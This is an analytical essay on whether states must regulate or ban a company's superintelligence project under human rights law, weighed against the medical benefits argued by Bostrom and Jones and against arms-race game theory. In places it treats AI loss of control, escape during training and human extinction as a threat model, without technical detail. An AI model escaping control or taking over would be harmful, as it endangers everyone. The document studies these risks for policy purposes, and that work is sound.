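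The prohibition on killing also binds states and not the company, so Druzin and colleagues rely on states' positive obligations. Their main text is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36 (2018) on Article 6 of the ICCPR*. The committee's independent experts monitor compliance with the ICCPR, and lawyers give their interpretations considerable weight, although these are not binding in themselves. According to the committee, states must exercise due diligence to protect people's lives against private parties. The duty extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state may violate it even if nobody dies. A government could therefore be in breach over superintelligence before any disaster, which is the only time a ruling could help.

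The comment also advises states to pay "due regard" to the precautionary approach, but it does so in its section on environmental degradation and climate change. During the drafting, a member of the UN Human Rights Committee proposed replacing "take due note of" with "have due regard for", though neither phrase would have given states a precise obligation.

Druzin and colleagues argue that the duty can protect people only if it covers uncertain dangers. They quote Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, who compared a last-minute intervention to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait islanders complained about rising seas and the committee considered threats to life 10 to 15 years away. But while the committee found violations of other rights, it found no violation of the right to life, because that period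 left Australia time to protect the islanders and, if necessary, relocate them. A government might likewise say that it still had time to act, though nobody could relocate humanity after losing control of a superintelligence.

In 2015 Voeneky asked how likely a threat must be before it counts as reasonably foreseeable, but she did not settle the question. She thought it well established that states must protect life, but doubted whether this includes a duty to assess risks when the probability is low and there is no concrete danger. Germany's Constitutional Court had met a similar problem in a case about the Large Hadron Collider. The right to life can therefore replace the disputed general principle of precaution as the basis for a duty to act, but someone still has to show that extinction through AI is more than an abstract possibility.

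### Dangerous activities and uncertain harm

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with this problem in cases about much smaller dangers. Its strictest test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a failure to prevent a killing. Under this test, the authorities breach the right to life if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The company could argue that the risk from its system is neither immediate nor clearly real.

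The Court has a broader approach to dangerous activities. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such activities, and require practical measures to protect the people endangered. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life because its authorities had done too little to protect people living beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where methane exploded in 1993 and 39 people died. An expert report had warned of the danger about two years earlier. The Court has applied similar duties to natural disasters, which helps Druzin and colleagues answer the objection that what a system does outside human control is nobody's act.

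*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) followed a cyanide spill from a gold mine. The Court cited the precautionary principle when it ruled that Romania had failed to assess the industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. But it found a violation of the right to private and family life, so the ruling supports the claim about the right to life only indirectly.

The newest ruling is closer to what Druzin and colleagues need. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), residents of an area near Naples complained about the dumping and burning of toxic waste. Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025) describes how criminal groups had run an illegal disposal system there for more than thirty years. The Court unanimously found that Italy had violated the residents' right to life. Francis Taylor Building's *Putting Out Fires*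 (2025), a note from a London barristers' chambers, reports that the Court had never before found a violation of that right in a case about environmental pollution.

The residents could not prove that the waste had made them ill. According to Blackstone Chambers, the Court took a precautionary approach and held that this scientific uncertainty did not relieve Italy of its duty to protect them. *The Case of Cannavacciuolo et al. (ECtHR)* (2025) adds that the Court accepted for the first time that widespread and complex pollution could pose a "real and imminent risk" to life. Meeting that standard had been the main obstacle for people threatened by a general danger rather than a particular attacker.

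These cases still resemble superintelligence only in part, because their hazards were known to exist. In Italy, toxic waste in the ground and smoke in the air were known to be deadly, and the uncertainty was about which illnesses they had caused. In Turkey, methane had built up in a rubbish tip, and a report had warned about it. With superintelligence, experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all. The Court has relaxed the standard for linking a known hazard to its victims, but it has not yet ruled that a state must act against a hazard whose existence serious scientists dispute.

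The climate cases have the same limit. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who argued that their government was doing too little about global warming. Among other failings, Switzerland had not set a numerical cap on its remaining emissions. The Court found a violation of the right to private and family life and did not decide the claim about the right to life. It could draw on decades of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but there is no comparable consensus about whether AI could cause human extinction.

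The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went furthest, in an advisory opinion on the climate emergency published in July 2025. A majority of its judges declared that the prohibition on causing irreversible damage to the climate and the environment is a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty can set aside. It would be odd for the law to forbid such damage so strictly but place no limits on risking human extinction. That is an argument by analogy, however, and the judges were divided even on the environmental rule.

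### Duties to people abroad

States owe human rights duties mainly to people within their territory or under their control, so a person in Kenya may have no claim against the American government, even though the same catastrophe would kill people in both countries. The Human Rights Committee includes people abroad if a state's "military or other activities" affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that this arguably widens the usual test of whether the state controls the person. The Inter-American Court took a similarly broad view in 2017, advising that states can be responsible for serious harm abroad from activities on their territory.

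The European Court is stricter about jurisdiction. On the day it ruled for the Swiss women, it rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against Portugal and 32 other countries. It held that being affected by emissions from those 32 countries did not bring the applicants within their jurisdiction.

Whether states owe duties to people abroad may matter less for extinction risks than it first appears. A project that could kill everyone threatens the people of the country where it takes place, and that country undoubtedly owes them protection. If its government protected them adequately, it would protect everyone else too. The question mainly affects who can complain, and it is pressing for people in countries that have no leading AI companies and depend on other governments to act.

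Enforcement is a greater difficulty. Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it already has courts and committees that can hear complaints. But Vöneky (2020) points out in *Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* that the United States, where several of the leading companies are based, does not accept that the Covenant obliges it to protect life against private parties. It submitted its objection in 2017, while the Human Rights Committee was drafting its comment. China has signed but not ratified the Covenant. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state. It probably does, but the United States could accept a customary ban on arbitrary killing and still deny a customary duty to control AI companies.

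In Europe, where the duty is well established, finding someone who can sue may be hard. The associations that joined the case against Italy failed because the pollution had not directly affected them. A campaign group worried about superintelligence might face the same objection, and an individual would have to explain why the danger threatened them more than anyone else. The Swiss association succeeded in 2024 under special rules that the Court created for climate change.

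### Warnings from human rights bodies

On 7 September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on what AI should never be allowed to do. Türk's speech cannot create legal obligations, and his call for new red lines suggests that he thinks the existing rules are not enough. His warning could still matter legally, because the duty to protect life depends on what a government could reasonably foresee, and a government would struggle to claim it had no warning after the UN's most senior human rights official described the danger.

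The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard similar warnings during its inquiry into AI. Its chair, Lord Alton, quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats (Alton, 2025, *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*). The committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) lists Roman Yampolskiy among the December witnesses. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote a book arguing that AI is uncontrollable.

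The summary of *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights published on 14 September 2026, does not mention extinction. It concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy, with examples such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. The committee asks for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on "the most dangerous uses" of AI, and it gave the government two months to respond. Such a regulator might eventually supervise the company's project too. But the committee argues from harms that people already suffer, so it did not have to settle how likely a catastrophe is. A ban on dangerous *uses* might also come too late if the danger lies in building the system.

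### Weighing freedom of research

The company's researchers, at least, have rights too. Germany's constitution expressly protects freedom of research, and the main human rights treaties protect it as part of freedom of thought and expression. In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, Voeneky (2018) argues that governing these risks should be a priority for all states, and asks how far human rights can provide the foundation. In the 2020 paper, she answers that human rights law should protect both the public and the scientists. In her view, how far a state may limit research depends on how probable and how severe the harm would be.

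Druzin and colleagues treat the benefits of AI differently than she does. They distinguish choosing "cost-effective" measures under Principle 15 from weighing costs against benefits. In their view, as under Steel's efficiency requirement, a government should choose the cheapest measure that protects people well enough, but not settle for weaker protection because superintelligence might cure dementia.

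Vöneky also rejects comparing costs and benefits as the main standard, partly because nobody can quantify the benefits of basic research or the risk that criminals will misuse its results. But she thinks a rational assessment of risks and benefits should help to interpret the rights on both sides, and she warns against disproportionate restrictions even where the probability of harm is low or unknown. On her view, the possible cures count in the company's favour but do not decide the case. Her approach seems closer to how courts reason about rights.

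She also answers the objection that human rights law cannot apply to extinction because human rights belong to individuals and not to humanity. She replies that humanity consists of individuals, and that many children born now will live for more than 70 years. States should therefore consider dangers over roughly that period. Most forecasts of superintelligence fall within it, so her argument works without giving rights to future generations.

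### Reasonable care or a ban

Even if the company's country accepts a duty to protect its people from superintelligence, it does not necessarily have to ban the project. Druzin and colleagues argue for a duty to regulate but leave the form of regulation open. The European Court gives governments a "margin of appreciation", or room to choose their own means, and does not impose impossible or disproportionate burdens on them. Due diligence is a duty to make a serious effort, so a state that took every reasonable precaution would not be in breach merely because something went wrong.

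Reasonable care would still require much more than most governments do now. Judging by the cases on dangerous activities, the government would have to investigate the risk and keep investigating as the systems improved. It would also need to license the project, inspect it and tell the public what it had found. Court orders to act can be specific. In *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform. Druzin and colleagues would add criminal liability. If an AI system killed people without ending humanity, the state would have to investigate those responsible, and engineers who had gone ahead knowing they could not predict its behaviour should bear heightened responsibility.

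States may also have to cooperate. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held, in a case Ireland brought over a nuclear fuel plant in Britain, that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them. For AI, a duty to cooperate could matter more than a purely national duty, since a project that one country forbids can move to another.

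Some legal materials point towards prohibition. Druzin and colleagues write that if developers cannot design AI that respects the right to life, states will have to reconsider whether AI programmes are compatible with that right. They also cite the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses, but leaves it free to decide against one.

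A duty to ban could arise if nothing milder would work. In Vöneky's view, states have wide discretion over how they protect life, provided their measures are not ineffective. If inspectors could not detect a dangerous system before it escaped, for instance, licensing would protect nobody and the government would have to stop the project. Campaigners who asked a court to order this would need evidence that milder measures were bound to fail. A government that chose to impose a ban would need much the same evidence to defend it against the affected company. Sweden lost the *Enhorn* case because it lacked such evidence.

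## The case that science and medicine can justify some risk

The patients whom the company hopes to cure also have a right to life. If superintelligence would have produced treatments for cancer and dementia, a successful ban would lead to deaths as well as protect lives. The strongest argument for the project is that the benefits could be worth even a real chance of extinction.

### The right to science

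International law supports the company's aim. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the "freedom indispensable for scientific research". China has ratified this covenant, while the United States has only signed it. The reverse is true of the covenant that protects the right to life.

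The most detailed interpretation is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020), which is not binding in itself. The committee says researchers may choose their own aims and methods and work with colleagues abroad. It also says states must actively promote science and should first fund research that meets the greatest needs, including in health. The company can therefore appeal both to its researchers' freedom and to its future patients' interest in new medicine.

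Neither claim is absolute. A state may limit the right by law for the general welfare, as long as the limit passes the necessity and balance steps of the proportionality test. Limits on the content of research need an especially strong justification. The committee applies this standard even to the treaties on illegal drugs, under which states restrict research on substances such as cannabis. It objects that some substances were classified with too little scientific support, given the evidence that cannabis can treat certain epilepsies. A state that banned superintelligence research would also need an especially strong justification.

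Yet in the same document, the committee endorses the precautionary principle for unacceptable harm, which it defines to include threats to human life and serious, effectively irreversible harm. The committee admits that using the principle to restrict research itself is controversial, applies it more readily to the use of results, and warns that precaution should not prevent beneficial progress. In disputed cases, it wants the public to know the risks and decide whether they are acceptable.

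The company's project is hard to classify under this distinction. The committee counts technology as an application of science, so a law against building certain systems might need only the ordinary justification. But MIRI's draft treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, which is a restriction on content. The distinction also works badly for AI in general, because training a system is both the experiment and the manufacture of the dangerous product.

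People who fear the project can also invoke the right to science, but their claim is weaker. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Is there a Right to be Protected from the Adverse Effects*, the right almost certainly includes access to the benefits of science, while the basis for a right to protection from its harms is less clear. The right to life gives these opponents a stronger argument. The right to science only establishes that curing disease is a legitimate aim, and the company still has to show how much risk that aim can justify.

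### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who did much to make extinction a serious academic subject, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes radically. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does.

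His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes, new medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

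(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Earlier examples here assumed that extinction was 1,000 times as bad as the cures were good. On Bostrom's figures, extinction costs each person 40 years and success gains each person 1,360, so the benefit is 34 times the loss.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. The result also depends on valuing every year equally. Most people would refuse a coin toss between dying now and doubling their remaining lifespan, so Bostrom tries a model in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. The adjustment is mild. With the parameter he takes from health economics, a person would refuse the coin toss for a doubled lifespan but accept it for a tripled one.

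Never launching is also not the only alternative, since people could wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's timing model assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a constant percentage each year, while existing people keep dying at a constant rate. His formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
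| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and when it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate or the initial risk is very high. Even then, the best time to launch comes at a level of risk that would horrify most people. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that level is about 19%.

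That figure is probably too high even on Bostrom's own approach. To get a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, he gives every existing person a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Among about 8 billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The actual rate of 170,000 a day is about 62 million a year, because so many people are young and will die decades from now. If the model used today's death rate, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6%, although this threshold would rise as the existing population aged.

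Waiting is also worse for some people than for others. Someone with dementia may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can easily wait that long. Bostrom argues that policies giving extra weight to the worst-off should therefore aim for an earlier launch.

In his more elaborate models, the best approach is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. For anyone worried about loss of control, this is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that a superintelligence will stay contained during testing. If it might escape during training, the greatest danger comes before the pause.

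In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only how long and how well people alive today will live, although many people also care about what happens after their deaths. Häggström thinks the average person would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a 1,000-year life. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, whereas a surgeon asks the patient first and the operation endangers no one else.

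Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand more generally for the expected share of the population that dies. In that case, the simple model would also approve a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the remaining 4% extremely long lives. This is another problem for the model, because few people would call that outcome a medical success.

In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors, and he says in the paper itself that it does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. That criticism does not refute the narrower point that waiting has a death toll, which a government that bans the project should include in the comparison.

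### Jones on wealth, health and extinction

The economist Charles Jones of Stanford University reaches more cautious results by a similar method. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might end it. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). Society chooses *T* to maximise expected welfare:

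e^(−*δT*) × (*N*/*ρ*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

Here *N* is the population, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *u* is the value a person gets from a year at a given level of consumption. Death has a value of zero. *N* and *ρ* multiply the gains and the losses equally, so they do not affect the choice.

Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if *g* is greater than *δ* × *v*, where *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States, because official figures imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10% gain, so society should not use the AI at all. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss is 6%, and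 society should use the AI until *v* reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a parameter *γ*. At *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. At higher values, welfare approaches a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. With an annual risk of 1%, the model gives:

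| *γ* | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so the table is not a forecast. It does show that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on how much extra wealth improves people's lives. If people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming much richer, they should risk very little for it. Poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption, and Jones notes that they would be more willing to take the risk.

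In his second model, Jones adds medicine. Adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and annual mortality either stays the same or falls by half.

| *γ* | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
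|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At *γ* = 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%. A year of life in America today is already worth 6 out of a possible 7 in the model, so more wealth can add little. This limit does not apply to the gains from longer lives. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and a 1% death rate raises the effective discount to 2%. Halving mortality lowers it to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more and is enough by itself to justify a risk of 25%.

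The company therefore has a stronger case when it appeals to cures than when it appeals to profits. On the assumptions most economists use, prosperity alone would justify an extinction risk of at most a few per cent, while a doubling of lifespans could justify more than a quarter. Even that is far below Bostrom's 97%. Putting a life expectancy of 1,400 years into Jones's model raises the highest justifiable risk at *γ* = 2 and 10% growth from 29% to about 50%, and most of the remaining gap between Jones's figure and Bostrom's comes from discounting.

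With infinite consumption and *γ* = 2, a lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because there is more future to lose. But if mortality halves, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. This is partly because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster. In a simpler example without that effect, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

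Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people regard extinction as worse, and that this could justify lower limits. His model also leaves out the option of waiting while the technology becomes safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include a pause, but later found an error in the code. The corrected version favours a pause in some cases where the original did not.

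### What the same arithmetic says about safety

Anyone who uses these methods to defend the project should also use them to decide how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual per capita income.

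How much a country should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. He also assumes that safety measures could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gives no value to future generations in this calculation.

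Nobody knows the right assumptions, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. On average, the best amount to spend on safety was 8.1% of national income a year. In about a third of the simulations, it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In 65%, it was at least 1%. Estimates of how well safety spending works are largely guesswork, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But anyone who defends the project by placing a high value on life can hardly object in principle to spending far more on safety.

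In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make a similar case using the cost-benefit rules that American agencies apply to road safety. They propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They estimate that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for a decade.

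The benefit therefore exceeds the cost even when counting only people in the United States. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the result barely depends on future generations. The weak point is the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as easy to reach but cannot measure. Most of the money would go to biological defence, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

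Their argument mainly supports safety research and public safeguards. They do not conclude that governments should stop dangerous technology regardless of what people would lose. A policy that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might deprive living people of cures, and they think voters would reject it. Neglecting cheap safety measures would badly weaken a government's claim that only a ban could protect people, or a company's claim that its risk was necessary.

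### The bird flu experiments

Scientists have already had to weigh medical benefits against a possible global catastrophe. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know which mutations might make it spread more easily, so health agencies could watch for them and prepare vaccines.

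An American biosecurity board first recommended publishing the results without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It changed its position in 2012 after reviewing revised versions of the two papers, and both appeared in full. Meanwhile, influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

The dispute then turned to laboratory accidents. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied the rate of accidental infections in comparable American laboratories by the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Based on how many people a pandemic might kill, they estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

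Fouchier replied in 2015 that general accident statistics did not describe his laboratory, which had specialised equipment and vaccinated staff. He calculated that an accident there would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. No laboratory's safety record could support such confidence, and a calculation like this can easily miss an accident nobody thought of. On the other hand, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range was so wide because they did not know how the modified viruses would behave in humans. Experts disagreed by a factor of millions about a familiar kind of laboratory accident, so estimates of the risk from superintelligence deserve even less confidence.

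Critics also asked whether the experiments were needed. Lipsitch and the epidemiologist Alison Galvani argued in 2014 that safer research, such as comparing the genetic sequences of existing viruses or testing individual viral proteins, could provide much the same knowledge and might do more for public health. Defenders answered that only experiments with a complete virus in a living animal could show whether it would spread.

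In October 2014 the US government paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Reviewers had to consider whether the potential benefits justified the risks, and whether an equally effective but less dangerous method could answer the same question. The second requirement is very close to the strict version of the necessity step, applied to the project instead of the restriction.

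President Trump considered this oversight inadequate. His May 2025 executive order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible, in countries such as China and Iran. It also suspended such federally funded research in the United States until a stricter policy was ready. The order relied mainly on control of federal funding, which would do little to restrain a company developing superintelligence with its own money.

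### Mirror life

Scientists reached a more restrictive conclusion about mirror life. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, and might have few natural predators to stop it from spreading.

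Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade. They still called for an end to research aimed at creating one, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves. They were in effect asking to reverse the burden of proof because of a plausible mechanism for harm, without waiting for an accident.

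Medicine stood to lose little because the scientists wanted work on mirror-image molecules to continue. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they could be used in long-lasting drugs, and chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. The scientists also gave their warning before an industry had developed around mirror bacteria, whereas several large companies are already competing to build superintelligence.

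### Whether the cures need superintelligence

The company's case would be much weaker if researchers could also get AI's medical benefits without the risk. Narrower AI systems already predict protein structures and help find new drugs, and a system that does only this has no obvious way to take control of anything. If such tools could eventually cure cancer and dementia, the project would fail the necessity step, however valuable the cures were.

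The only benefit that counts toward justifying the risk is what superintelligence adds to the best safer alternative. In Jones's model, with *γ* = 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk is 29% if only superintelligence can halve mortality. If narrower tools would halve it anyway, the limit falls to about 4%, because superintelligence would then add only faster economic growth. If they achieved half of that improvement, the limit would be about 18%.

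Bostrom partly agrees, writing that an anti-ageing breakthrough from narrower AI or ordinary research could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year delay than during a ten-year delay now. But modest progress would not change his simple comparison much. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 94%, since 80 years is still a small fraction of 1,400.

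Defenders of the project can also doubt that narrower tools will be enough. Predicting a protein's shape is a well-defined task, but understanding dementia may require a system that can form theories, plan experiments and combine evidence from many fields. As a medical AI gains these abilities, it becomes more like the system people fear. It might also be able to design pathogens, which would bring it under the American bill's ban on "precursor characteristics".

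Even a superintelligence could not deliver cures at once. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because new medicines must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Much of this delay would also apply to medicines that a superintelligence designed, unless it could predict their effects in humans well enough to make most trials unnecessary. If those medicines took ten years to reach patients, the deaths during those years would occur whether or not the government allowed the project, and a ban would be responsible only for later deaths.

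The company's claim is therefore strongest for diseases that no safer method can cure, but nobody yet knows which those are. A government could find out more by generously funding narrower medical AI while restricting superintelligence. Patients would get their cures without the risk if the safer tools succeeded. If those tools stalled for years on a disease such as dementia, the company would have better evidence that superintelligence was necessary.

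## The case that defence can justify the risk

A government that rejects the company's medical argument may still hesitate to ban the project, because a hostile state might build superintelligence anyway. People would then face the same risk of extinction despite the ban, and if they survived, they might have to live under that state's rule.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that democracies had to get it first. He thought a large lead would also make accidents less likely, because the leader could use part of it for safety work. The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to build human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

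### If a rival will build it anyway

Suppose that, for the company's country, winning safely is worth 1, living under the rival's domination is worth 0, and extinction is worth −*C*. If nobody builds superintelligence, neither country dominates the other, which is worth 0.5. So *C* is how much worse extinction is than domination by the rival, taking the gap between such domination and winning safely as one unit.

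Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if anyone builds the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) bases this figure on surveys of AI researchers. If both countries build it, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The company's country builds | 0.425 − 0.15*C* | 0.85 − 0.15*C* |
| The company's country holds back | −0.15*C* | 0.5 |

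If the rival is certain to build, building is better by 0.425, whatever the value of *C*. Even someone who thinks extinction is a million times worse than subjugation has no reason to hold back, because holding back does not make extinction less likely. Maximin gives no reason to hold back either, since extinction is the worst outcome of both choices. If the rival would hold back, however, building is better only when *C* is below about 2.3. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than subjugation should then want both countries to hold back.

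The argument therefore works only if the rival would build regardless and the risk would stay the same when a second country joined in. Suppose the rival would run a 10% risk if it worked alone, but competition would make both sides careless and raise the risk to 15%. Building would then be better only if *C* were below 8.5. Joining the race could also reduce the total risk, if the company's country were much more careful than its rival and its victory were therefore safer for everyone. Aschenbrenner's argument about a lead relies on this possibility, but a country can use its lead to improve safety only if it is willing to slow down.

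### When holding back is rational

Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that a country that pauses is sure to lose. In their model, pausing slows a country down but makes its system completely safe. If two countries are equal and one pauses while the other races, the one that pauses wins about 18% of the time. Pausing therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%.

Their formulas give two thresholds for *C*. A country should pause if its rival pauses when

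*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1,

and should pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything), and *σ* is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The country's chance of losing when both follow the same policy is *q*. With different assumptions, the thresholds are:

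| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Equal countries, more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Equal countries, smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| Country far ahead (*q* = 5%), *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | Always | Always |
| Country far behind (*q* = 95%), *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 3.9 | *C* above 17.7 |

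A country with a big lead has the weakest reason to race, which weakens the argument of politicians who cite their country's lead as a reason not to slow down. A country far behind is more likely to take the risk. But the model treats the contest as a single decision, so a pause slows the leader by a fixed amount. A pause lasting many years could use up any lead.

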